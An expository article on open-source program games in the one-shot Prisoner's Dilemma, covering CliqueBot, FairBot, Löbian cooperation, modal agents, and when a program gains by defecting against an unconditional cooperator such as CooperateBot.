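# When a program should defect against an unconditional cooperator, and how it can misidentify its opponent

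## Programs that read each other's code, and how they come to cooperate

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move, and the two moves determine the payoffs. Economists, computer scientists and logicians have studied such games mainly through the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the standard analysis recommends that both players defect, although both would be better off if neither did. Programs that can read each other's code sometimes manage to cooperate instead, but they also have to work out what kind of opponent they face. A program gains by defecting against an opponent that cooperates with everyone, but it loses the benefits of mutual cooperation if it defects against one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return. The opponent's source code contains the information needed to tell these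 two kinds apart, but a program has to reason about the code to do so, and it can make mistakes.

### The dilemma and its payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). "One-shot" means that they play once, with no later round in which to reward or punish. Every worked example here has the same payoffs, with the row player's number first:

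| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Against a cooperator, defection earns 3 and cooperation earns 2. Against a defector, defection earns 0 and cooperation earns −1. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, since it earns one unit more whatever the other player does. It also lowers the other player's payoff by three, so two players who both defect get 0 each when they could have had 2. The exact numbers matter little. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) requires only that exploiting a cooperator pays most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited.

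Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two more arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Defecting also has a better worst-case payoff than cooperating, 0 rather than −1.

Anatol Rapoport offered a counterargument in the 1960s. He suggested that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, much as two good students reach the same answer to a sum. If so, the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player should prefer mutual cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning "superrationality". It requires inferring "whatever I choose, the other will choose" from "we are alike", and philosophers have never agreed on whether a player may reason that way.

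Howard avoided the dispute by replacing the players with programs and dropping any assumption about rationality. K. G. Binmore, a game theorist, had suggested studying players who carry their Gödel numbers on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, in this case the text of a program, so each player could read the other's full method of deciding. Binmore held that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, but Howard used his idea to produce cooperation.

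### Submitting a program instead of a move

X(Y) denotes the move that program X returns when it receives the text of program Y. If one player submits X and the other submits Y, the moves are X(Y) and Y(X), and the table above gives the payoffs. Each player's only choice is which program to submit, so the Prisoner's Dilemma is now part of a larger game whose strategies are programs.

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) named the solution of this larger game. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. The construction uses an idea that goes back to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file that another program can read and compare with other files.

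The dominance argument compares two moves while holding the opponent's move fixed. In a program game, the opponent's program reads the submitted code before it moves, so submitting a different program may change the opponent's move as well as the player's own. Defecting is still one unit better than cooperating against any given move, but a program that always defects is not necessarily the best one to submit.

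CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. Both are fixed programs, meaning that they ignore their opponent's code. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no replacement can earn more than 0 against an opponent that always defects. Two CooperateBots do not, since either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by switching to DefectBot. If players could choose only fixed programs, the program game would reproduce the original dilemma. A better equilibrium requires a conditional cooperator, a program whose cooperation depends on what its opponent does or can be proved to do.

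### Cooperating with an exact copy

A conditional cooperator could predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's program on its own code. Howard noticed that this fails if the opponent does the same, because each program simulates the other simulating it, without end, and neither ever reaches a move.

Howard's alternative was a program that does not try to predict anything. It checks whether the opponent's text is identical to its own, cooperates if so, and otherwise defects:

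```
CliqueBot(X):
    if X is the same text as CliqueBot: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

Howard called the strategy MIRROR. R. P. McAfee had found it independently in an unpublished 1984 article, which Howard learned of just before his own paper went to print, and Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) because it cooperates only within a clique of its own copies.

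A program can check whether another program is identical to it without containing an endless series of copies of its own text. Howard first showed how in plain English. His algorithm consists of some instructions followed by a second copy of the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions direct the reader to check that the candidate program begins with the quoted text, and that the rest of the candidate is the same text in quotation marks. One quotation serves for both checks, so the algorithm needs no further copies. Howard's appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC. Programmers call this device a quine, and Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs in any ordinary language can obtain their own text in this way.

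A pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. When both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects. The best possible payoff against a defector is 0, so switching lowers the player's payoff by at least 2.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Howard imagined a tournament with five DefectBots and five copies of the self-recognising program, in which each program plays every other program once. With the payoffs used here, each DefectBot scores 0, while each self-recogniser scores 2 against each of the other four copies, for a total of 8.

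The scheme's weakness is that programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their code is written differently. Howard noted that someone could insert a few extra spaces into a line of his BASIC program and adjust the stored copy to match. The new program would behave the same way but belong to a different type, and the two types would defect against each other forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the original would even defect against a copy that differs only by a comment, a remark in the source code that has no effect on what the program does. A version in C++ and a version in Python would also defect against each other. Even the two inventors' programs would have failed to recognize each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, as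 LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*.

CliqueBot would do a little better if it carried the texts of several programs and cooperated with any of them. But the programmers would then have to make all the judgements about whom to trust, and anticipate one another before the game begins. A more ambitious fix would compare what the programs do and ignore how they are written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, explain that this fails in general because whether two arbitrary programs behave alike is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly in every case. They instead replace ordinary programs with small decision trees whose branches depend on the other player's behaviour, and look for outcomes in which all the conditions are consistent. Barasz and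 colleagues object that many interesting pairs have several consistent outcomes, or none, so the method does not determine what a program should do.

A conditional cooperator needs a way to establish what its opponent will do against it, without running the opponent or matching its text. Mathematical proof is one way to do this.

### Proofs about programs, and proofs about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, covering addition, multiplication and induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The main rule derives "ψ" from "φ" and "if φ then ψ". A program can check such a list mechanically, so it can also search for proofs. It goes through all possible texts in order of length, checks each one, and stops if it finds a valid proof of the statement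 it is looking for.

PA deals only with numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to encode text as numbers, so statements about programs can be written as statements of arithmetic. One such statement is "X cooperates with Y", written [X(Y) = C], which PA may or may not prove. If X finishes its computation and returns C, PA has a proof of this that traces the computation step by step. Other proofs about programs don't trace a computation. For example, PA has a very short proof that CooperateBot returns C on every input, because this follows from the structure of the program.

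Proofs are texts too, so the same encoding lets PA make statements about proofs in PA. The box is the notation for this. "□φ" is the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in PA. Three facts about the box carry most of what follows:

- If PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. The proof of φ is a definite text, and PA can check it.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone who has a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them into a proof of ψ.
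- PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact over again, with PA itself now able to establish it.

A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound, and all the results below assume this. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that the system not prove a contradiction. The consistency of PA is the statement ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥", where ⊥ is some fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

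If PA is sound, then □φ → φ is true for every φ, meaning that any statement provable in PA is true. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ itself.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA can therefore prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

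Löb was answering a question from Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and showed that a consistent system cannot prove it. Henkin asked about a sentence δ equivalent to its own *provability*, so that PA proves δ ↔ □δ. As Open Logic Project's *Löb's Theorem* points out, Gödel's argument does not settle whether δ is provable, because neither supposing that δ has a proof nor supposing that it has none leads to a contradiction. But PA proves □δ → δ, which is half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem PA proves δ.

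The proof of the theorem is worth seeing, because the cooperation of programs depends on it. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which Gödel's methods always supply, such that PA proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of these lines in turn:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by boxing line 1 and distributing the box.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by distributing the box again.
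4. □ψ → □φ, because □ψ already gives □□ψ.
5. □ψ → φ, from line 4 and the assumption □φ → φ.
6. ψ, because line 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
7. □ψ, because PA has just proved ψ.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When φ is the contradiction ⊥, the statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. If PA proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The same argument applies to every system that contains PA and whose axioms a program can list.

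We can still add the consistency of PA as an axiom, ¬□⊥, which gives the system PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so PA+2 adds that as another axiom, and so on. In general, PA+0 is PA itself, and PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom ¬□…□⊥, which has n+1 boxes.

The step from PA to PA+1 matters even with the simplest opponent, DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves the missing statement immediately. A program whose opponent decides by searching for proofs will often need to know that some search fails, and for this it needs PA+1 or something stronger.

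Patrick LaVictoire explained why this branch of logic should matter to programs that play games in a primer that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, announced in *New report* (2015). He wrote that Löb's theorem captures the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. A program faces this kind of self-reference when its opponent is reading its code.

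### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(X):
    search for a proof in PA that X(FairBot) = C
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

As a formula, the rule is [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C]. The program refers to itself, using the same technique that lets CliqueBot contain its own text. Duclaux and colleagues use the name DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") for a version that limits the length of proofs.

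FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound system proves only true statements, so the opponent does cooperate. Consistency alone would not give this protection. For example, a FairBot could search for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because PA cannot refute the added axiom, but the axiom is false. Against an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent, this FairBot would find a proof that the opponent cooperates and would therefore cooperate, but the opponent would defect.

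It is less clear what FairBot does against a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation fits this definition, since both searches would then succeed, but mutual defection seems to fit equally well, since both would then fail. Most people conclude that the copies defect. They reason that each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is written to cooperate without one, so both searches should fail. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and that all of them answered wrongly at first, as he had.

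The two FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this first, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof with his permission. If the two programs are identical, the proof is short. Let φ be the statement [FB(FB) = C], which is Henkin's sentence in the form of a computer program. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ.

But CliqueBot could already handle the easy case of identical programs. FairBot improves on it because two FairBots cooperate even when different people wrote them in different ways. For two such FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂, let A be the statement that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and let B be the statement that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁. PA proves each of the following lines.

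1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). FB₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FB₁ does, and the other way round. PA sees this by inspecting the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each one separately.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
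5. A ∧ B. Line 4 has the form □φ → φ, with "both cooperate" in the place of φ, and Löb's theorem delivers φ.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program's search finds this proof or another proof of the same fact, so each program returns C. The argument uses only line 1, which holds for any two programs that each cooperate on finding a proof that the other cooperates, so the programs don't need to share any text.

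Both searches succeed because FairBot accepts any valid proof, and Löb's theorem provides one that is only a few lines long. This proof uses general facts about the existence of proofs, so it does not need to retrace the opponent's search. Retracing that search would never end, because it would include retracing FairBot's own search, and so on. The guess that both searches fail rests on the mistaken idea that a proof search requires this retracing.

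A program that sounds more generous than FairBot can do worse against a copy of itself. Consider a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", prove that two such programs defect against each other and get 0 each. The logic doesn't favour cooperation as such. Barasz and colleagues say in a footnote that the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection breaks because FairBot has a positive criterion for action. Löb's theorem implies that the programs will make whichever move they require a proof to justify, and FairBot requires a proof to cooperate.

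Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, but for a different reason than two CliqueBots do. Each player earns 2, and could earn more only with a program that defects while FairBot cooperates with it. No such program exists, because FairBot is unexploitable. CliqueBot deters deviation by defecting whenever its opponent's text differs from its own, whereas FairBot defects only when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. FairBot's opponent can therefore have any text that leaves its cooperation provable.

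That tolerance goes a long way. *loebian cooperation version 2*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong with an early version of the result, describes a whole set of mutually cooperating programs that differ in coding style, in comments, in how long they search and in how strong a theory they use. Its basic program looks for a proof that the two players make the same move and cooperates if it finds one. Barasz and colleagues go further and allow FairBots whose proof systems contradict each other. A FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" and a FairBot that uses PA+1 still cooperate, because everything in the five-line proof is available in plain PA, which both systems contain. (The FairBot with the false axiom remains open to exploitation by other opponents, as above.)

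The definition is idealised, because a search through all possible proofs never stops if there is no proof to find, so FairBot would never defect. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic, where a true formula counts as cooperating and a false one as defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues let the programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof exists. A real program can only search for proofs up to some length, called its proof budget. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that FairBots with large enough budgets still cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics.

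### Working out a match stage by stage

FairBot belongs to a wider class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements about its opponent have proofs, and these statements concern how the opponent plays against the agent itself and against some simpler modal agents. CooperateBot and DefectBot also qualify, because they consult no proofs. CliqueBot does not, because it distinguishes between programs that behave the same way but have different code, which a modal agent never does.

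For modal agents nobody has to hunt for a clever proof like the one above. There is a mechanical method that finds the outcome of any match. It assigns each statement a truth value at stage 0, at stage 1, at stage 2 and so on, under a single rule:

> □φ holds at stage n if φ holds at every stage earlier than n.

Connectives such as "and" and "not" work as usual within a stage. The real outcome of the match is the value at which the statements settle.

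The rule removes the circularity that makes these matches confusing. A modal agent uses facts about its opponent only inside a box, and the value of a box at one stage depends only on earlier stages. For example, each program's move at stage 5 follows from the moves at stages 0 to 4, so one can work out the values stage by stage without guessing.

No stage comes before stage 0, so the condition "at every earlier stage" holds trivially and every boxed statement is true there, including □⊥. Stage 0 thus represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At stage 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ fails at stage 0, but □□⊥ is still true. This stage represents the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. Each further stage adds one more of the consistency assumptions that define the systems PA+n. If these systems are sound, all of the assumptions hold, which is why a statement's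 true value is the one it settles on rather than an earlier one. A statement that holds at every stage has a proof in PA, and one that holds from stage n onward has a proof in PA+n.

The justification comes from Kripke frames, structures of possible worlds that logicians use to interpret boxes. For the logic of provability, these frames reduce to chains in which each world has access to all the worlds below it. The stages are the worlds of such a chain. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that computes the outcome for any two modal agents from their definitions.

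**FairBot against FairBot.** At stage 0 every box is true, so both programs have the value C. At each later stage, a FairBot has the value C if its opponent had C at every earlier stage. Both had C at stage 0, so both have C at stage 1, and the same reasoning applies at every stage after that. The match settles at mutual cooperation, and since the value is C from stage 0 on, PA itself proves it. This method reaches the result of the five-line proof in a couple of steps, with Löb's theorem built into the rule for the box.

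**FairBot against DefectBot.** DefectBot has the value D at every stage. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |

FairBot cooperates at stage 0 only because that stage represents an inconsistent PA, which would prove even that DefectBot cooperates. From stage 1 on, the box fails because DefectBot defected at stage 0, so FairBot settles at D and both players earn 0. Because the value is stable only from stage 1, FairBot's defection can be proved in PA+1 but not in PA. Proving it requires that there be no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything. In the comments under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial on the possible-worlds method, its writer admits to having been surprised by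 the same result for a close relative of FairBot.

**FairBot against ContraryBot.** In a third match, the values take longer to settle. ContraryBot, the reverse of FairBot, defects if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. The stages still produce an answer, even though no pair of moves would be consistent if FairBot simply copied its opponent and ContraryBot simply did the opposite.

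| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| ContraryBot | D | D | C | C | C |

At stage 1, FairBot's only earlier move is C, so ContraryBot defects. At stage 2, FairBot's earlier moves are a C and a D, so the box fails and ContraryBot cooperates, as it does at every later stage. FairBot defects from stage 1 on, because ContraryBot's D at stage 0 is always among the earlier moves. FairBot therefore earns 3 and ContraryBot earns −1. ContraryBot does cooperate, but this can be proved only in PA+2, and FairBot searches for proofs in PA. The loose description of FairBot as a program that copies its opponent was wrong. FairBot responds to proofs of cooperation, and an opponent can cooperate even when PA cannot prove that it does.

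**FairBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot has the value C at every stage, so FairBot's box holds at every stage, and FairBot also has the value C at every stage. PA contains a very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, so both players earn 2.

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot but could have earned 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot cooperates whatever it reads. CliqueBot does earn 3, but only because it defects against everything except its own copies, and for the same reason it gets 0 against FairBot, where cooperation was possible. FairBot checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it, so it cannot distinguish CooperateBot from another FairBot. Barasz and colleagues consider FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot its main defect, and they designed PrudentBot, which also checks how the opponent plays against DefectBot, to correct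 it.

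## When defecting against an unconditional cooperator is the right move

FairBot gets one unit less by cooperating with CooperateBot than by defecting, but cooperating exposes it to no risk. Barasz and colleagues consider whether it is a merit that FairBot cooperates even with agents that trust it blindly. They answer that it is too tempting to think of programs as people here, and that in many real situations with the same structure, nobody would hesitate to defect. Others have given reasons not to defect against CooperateBot, some stronger than others.

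### A one-player problem

CooperateBot cooperates whichever program the other player submits, so the other player faces a one-player problem of choosing between 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. The dominance argument for defecting therefore applies, although it fails when a change of program can change the opponent's move.

Even the dispute over Rapoport's argument for cooperation doesn't arise here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out that dispute in terms of probabilities. Let p be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the player cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates if the player defects. With the payoffs used here:

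- cooperating earns 2p − (1 − p), which is 3p − 1, on average;
- defecting earns 3q on average.

Cooperating is better only if p exceeds q by more than one third. Evidential decision theory treats the player's own move as evidence about the opponent's, so between near-identical players it puts p close to 1 and q close to 0, and recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only the move's effects. Two players who choose separately cannot affect each other's choices, so it sets p equal to q and recommends defecting. Philosophers still defend both theories, but both recommend defecting against CooperateBot, because p and q are then both 1 on either theory.

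In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore wrote that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He objected to players who assume that their opponents reason as they do, comparing them to a bridge expert who usually loses but says he played correctly and would have won if the others had too. FairBot falls short of Binmore's standard because it earns only 2 against CooperateBot, which any program can exploit. That is the same payoff it gets against another FairBot, which no program can exploit.

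In a LessWrong post announcing the work of Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire applied the argument for defecting against unconditional cooperators to things that are not players. He wrote that the world does not come divided into agents and non-agents, and that any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict a person's actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. An agent that cooperated with every CooperateBot would end up making concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

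Barasz and colleagues give a more detailed example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, and would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus also has a "choice": it could mutate and make its host ill enough to need a hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. The host knows that such a mutation is very unlikely. Their payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Staying at home is defection, because it denies the virus new hosts, and the virus plays the part of CooperateBot by remaining mild. Nobody would conclude that the host should go out and infect friends because the virus stayed mild.

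The example is admittedly facetious, and according to a footnote, real cold viruses stay mild because a sicker host usually spreads them less. It is also persuasive partly because cooperating would harm the friends. But the serious point holds without them. Many things, from viruses to governments, seem to pursue goals, and almost any of them can be described as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma if we think broadly enough about what it might have done instead. A person who made it a rule to cooperate with all of them would owe favours to most of the world.

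### When the opponent's welfare matters

Defecting against CooperateBot raises the defector's payoff from 2 to 3 and lowers CooperateBot's from 2 to −1. Someone who cares about the opponent may think that gaining one unit doesn't justify making the opponent lose three.

Suppose a player values each unit of the opponent's payoff as much as w units of their own. Cooperating with CooperateBot is then worth 2 + 2w and defecting is worth 3 − w, so cooperating is better if w is greater than one third. LaVictoire and Barasz and colleagues both accept this, but reply that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma if a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator once everything the player cares about has been counted. LaVictoire mentions that people care about the interests of some things that cannot base their actions on a prediction of what people will do. A pet might be an example.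 Its owner has reason to be kind to it because the owner's payoff includes the pet's welfare, whether or not the pet has cooperated.

Concern for the opponent's welfare is also a poor defence of FairBot. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one and raises the opponent's by three whatever the opponent does, so the threshold of one third applies to DefectBot as well. A player should cooperate with both fixed programs if w, the weight it puts on the opponent's welfare, is above one third, and defect against both if w is below it. FairBot instead cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Someone could reply that CooperateBot deserves more concern because it cooperates, but then w depends on the opponent's conduct, and the payoffs have to include that dependence too.

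### Opponents that bound themselves to cooperate

A player who understood program games well could submit CooperateBot as a binding promise to cooperate. If other programs exploit such promises, players will stop making them, and everyone may be worse off. Binding oneself can be useful when others can see one's intentions. In discussing Peter Danielson's work on programs as players, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such transparent agents may do better with irrevocable "action protocols" than by following whatever intentions they have when they act.

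But a player who submits FairBot also makes a binding promise, to cooperate with every opponent that provably cooperates in return. FairBot earns 2 from those opponents and loses nothing to DefectBot. CooperateBot loses 1 to DefectBot and gives opponents no reason to cooperate, because it cooperates anyway. Exploiting CooperateBot therefore discourages unconditional promises but leaves conditional ones as attractive as before.

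Danielson and another philosopher, David Gauthier, proposed strategies that differ on exactly this point. Gauthier's "constrained maximization" cooperates if the opponent would cooperate in return, and otherwise defects. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation" also requires that the opponent would defect against a defector. Danielson wrote programs that approximate both strategies, since the rules as stated don't settle what such a program does against its own copy. With the payoffs used here, the programs earn:

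| | Against its own copy | Against the other strategy | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximization** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Reciprocal cooperation** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Danielson's program gains the extra unit by defecting against CooperateBot, without losing anything elsewhere in the table. Neither program handles every opponent, because some pairings loop forever.

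The worry about promises is more serious when one player has to act first. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, and by the next day his neighbour would have nothing to gain by repaying him. The later farmer expects this and does not help, so each gets 0 when both could have had 2.

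If the first farmer had helped, his neighbour would have seemed to be playing against CooperateBot, since the help could not be undone and defecting would earn 3. But whether the first farmer helps depends on what he expects from his neighbour. He helps, and both earn 2, if he can foresee that his neighbour will repay him, but he never helps a neighbour who is visibly disposed to take advantage of it. So a move can be settled before the other player acts and still have depended on what kind of player that is. The argument for defecting works only if the opponent would have made the same move whatever program the other player had submitted.

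This largely answers the worry about promises. Someone who would have promised anyone to cooperate is playing CooperateBot, and will cooperate even if exploited. But exploiting someone is a mistake if they promised to cooperate because they read the other player's program and saw that it would reciprocate, since they are not playing CooperateBot. Exploiting a CooperateBot could still deter onlookers from making promises, but that harm comes from how the onlookers respond.

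### The cost of telling opponents apart

FairBot runs a single search. A program that exploits CooperateBot also has to establish that its opponent would have cooperated anyway, which takes more computation and makes the program harder for others to analyse. It might be reasonable to cooperate with CooperateBot to keep the program simple.

Suppose the extra check lowers a program's payoff by k units in every match, and a share c of opponents are CooperateBots. The check gains one unit against each CooperateBot and nothing against anyone else, so it is worth making only if c is greater than k. If k is large or CooperateBots are rare, FairBot is the better program to submit. Some fixed programs also take more computation to check than others. CooperateBot has a single instruction, but another program might return C only after pages of irrelevant calculation.

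PrudentBot's treatment of CooperateBot is also harder for other programs to predict than FairBot's. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but Barasz and colleagues need PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot defects because its search for a proof in PA+1 fails, and proving that the search fails requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. An opponent that searches for proofs only in PA or PA+1 therefore cannot discover how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot.

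But this obscurity matters only when an opponent's move depends on how PrudentBot would play against CooperateBot. FairBot, for example, only has to prove that PrudentBot will cooperate with FairBot. PA proves that, and the two programs cooperate.

### Programs that reward or punish how others are treated

Some programs choose their moves based on how their opponent would play against CooperateBot. A player submits a program before knowing which opponent it will face, and an opponent with a strong enough proof system may be able to work out from the code how that program would play against CooperateBot. A program can therefore lose an opponent's cooperation because it would defect against CooperateBot, even if that match never takes place.

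Barasz and colleagues illustrate the problem with TrollBot, which cooperates with programs that cooperate with DefectBot:

```
TrollBot(X):
    search for a proof in PA that X(DefectBot) = C
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

This rule does not depend on how X plays against TrollBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot and both earn 2. FairBot and PrudentBot sensibly defect against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against them. They also defect, because they find no proof that TrollBot cooperates, and both players in each match earn 0.

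A program designed with TrollBot in mind could do better than CooperateBot by cooperating with the exact text of DefectBot and defecting against everything else. TrollBot would find a proof that this program cooperates with DefectBot, and would cooperate with it, so the program would earn 3. Against DefectBot, the program would earn −1 instead of the 0 it would get by defecting. Submitting it in place of an ordinary DefectBot would be worthwhile if TrollBots were more than a third as common as DefectBots.

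No program is best against every opponent, and TrollBot is an extreme case of this. Barasz and colleagues prove the general claim. Take any program X, and let Y be the program that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. X can earn at most 0 against Y, while any other program that defects against Y earns 3. DefectBot is one such program, and if X is DefectBot, a copy of it with an added comment is another. So X is not the best program to submit against Y. The economists Luca Anderlini and David Canning had already reached similar results for games between programs that read each other's code.

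Y depends on recognising a particular text, which modal agents cannot do, but they can still reward and punish behaviour. Barasz and colleagues report that if two modal agents play differently against at least one modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. PrudentBot and FairBot play differently against CooperateBot, so there is a modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against PrudentBot, and another that does the opposite.

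The mere possibility of punishment is therefore no reason to spare CooperateBot, because some possible opponent punishes every way of playing. What matters is how common such opponents are. Suppose that a share c of the opponents are CooperateBots, and that a share r are "protectors", which cooperate only with programs that cooperate both with them and with CooperateBot. Compare two programs that differ only in whether they spare CooperateBot, and in what follows from that:

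| Opponent | Share | Earned by sparing CooperateBot | Earned by exploiting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | c | 2 | 3 |
| Protector | r | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 1 − c − r | the same | the same |

Compared with cooperating, exploiting CooperateBot gains a program 1 in each match against a CooperateBot and loses it 2 in each match against a protector, where it gives up mutual cooperation. If c is the share of CooperateBots among its opponents and r is the share of protectors, the program gains c and loses 2r per match on average, so exploiting is better only if c is greater than 2r. In 100 matches with 30 CooperateBots and 10 protectors, the program gains 30 and loses 20, ending 10 ahead. With 20 protectors, it loses 40 and ends 10 behind.

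Other programs could do the opposite, cooperating only with programs that both cooperate with them and defect against CooperateBot. If these make up a share s of the opponents, exploiting CooperateBot gains c + 2s and loses 2r. The values of r and s depend on which programs people choose to write, so they need not be equal. A player who has no idea which is larger might still treat them as equal, in which case 2s and 2r cancel out and exploitation is worthwhile if there are any CooperateBots at all.

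Barasz and colleagues argue that such programs will be rare. They expect to find fixed programs and programs whose moves depend meaningfully on predictions of what others will do, but they do not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. LaVictoire similarly argues that nobody trying to win would write the programs that favour CooperateBot over PrudentBot. Neither claim is a theorem, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether the reasoning can be made precise.

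A reader's comment under LaVictoire's announcement describes programs that reward leniency without any intention to cause trouble. They come in levels. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Each higher level runs its opponent's program against the level below and copies the move that the opponent makes there. Someone might well write a program like this to cooperate by simulation, because every simulation is one level lower than the last and the process ends at CooperateBot, as long as the opponent always returns a move. The payoffs against the first few levels are:

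| Submitted program | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with every level | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defects against level 0 only | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Defects against every level | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

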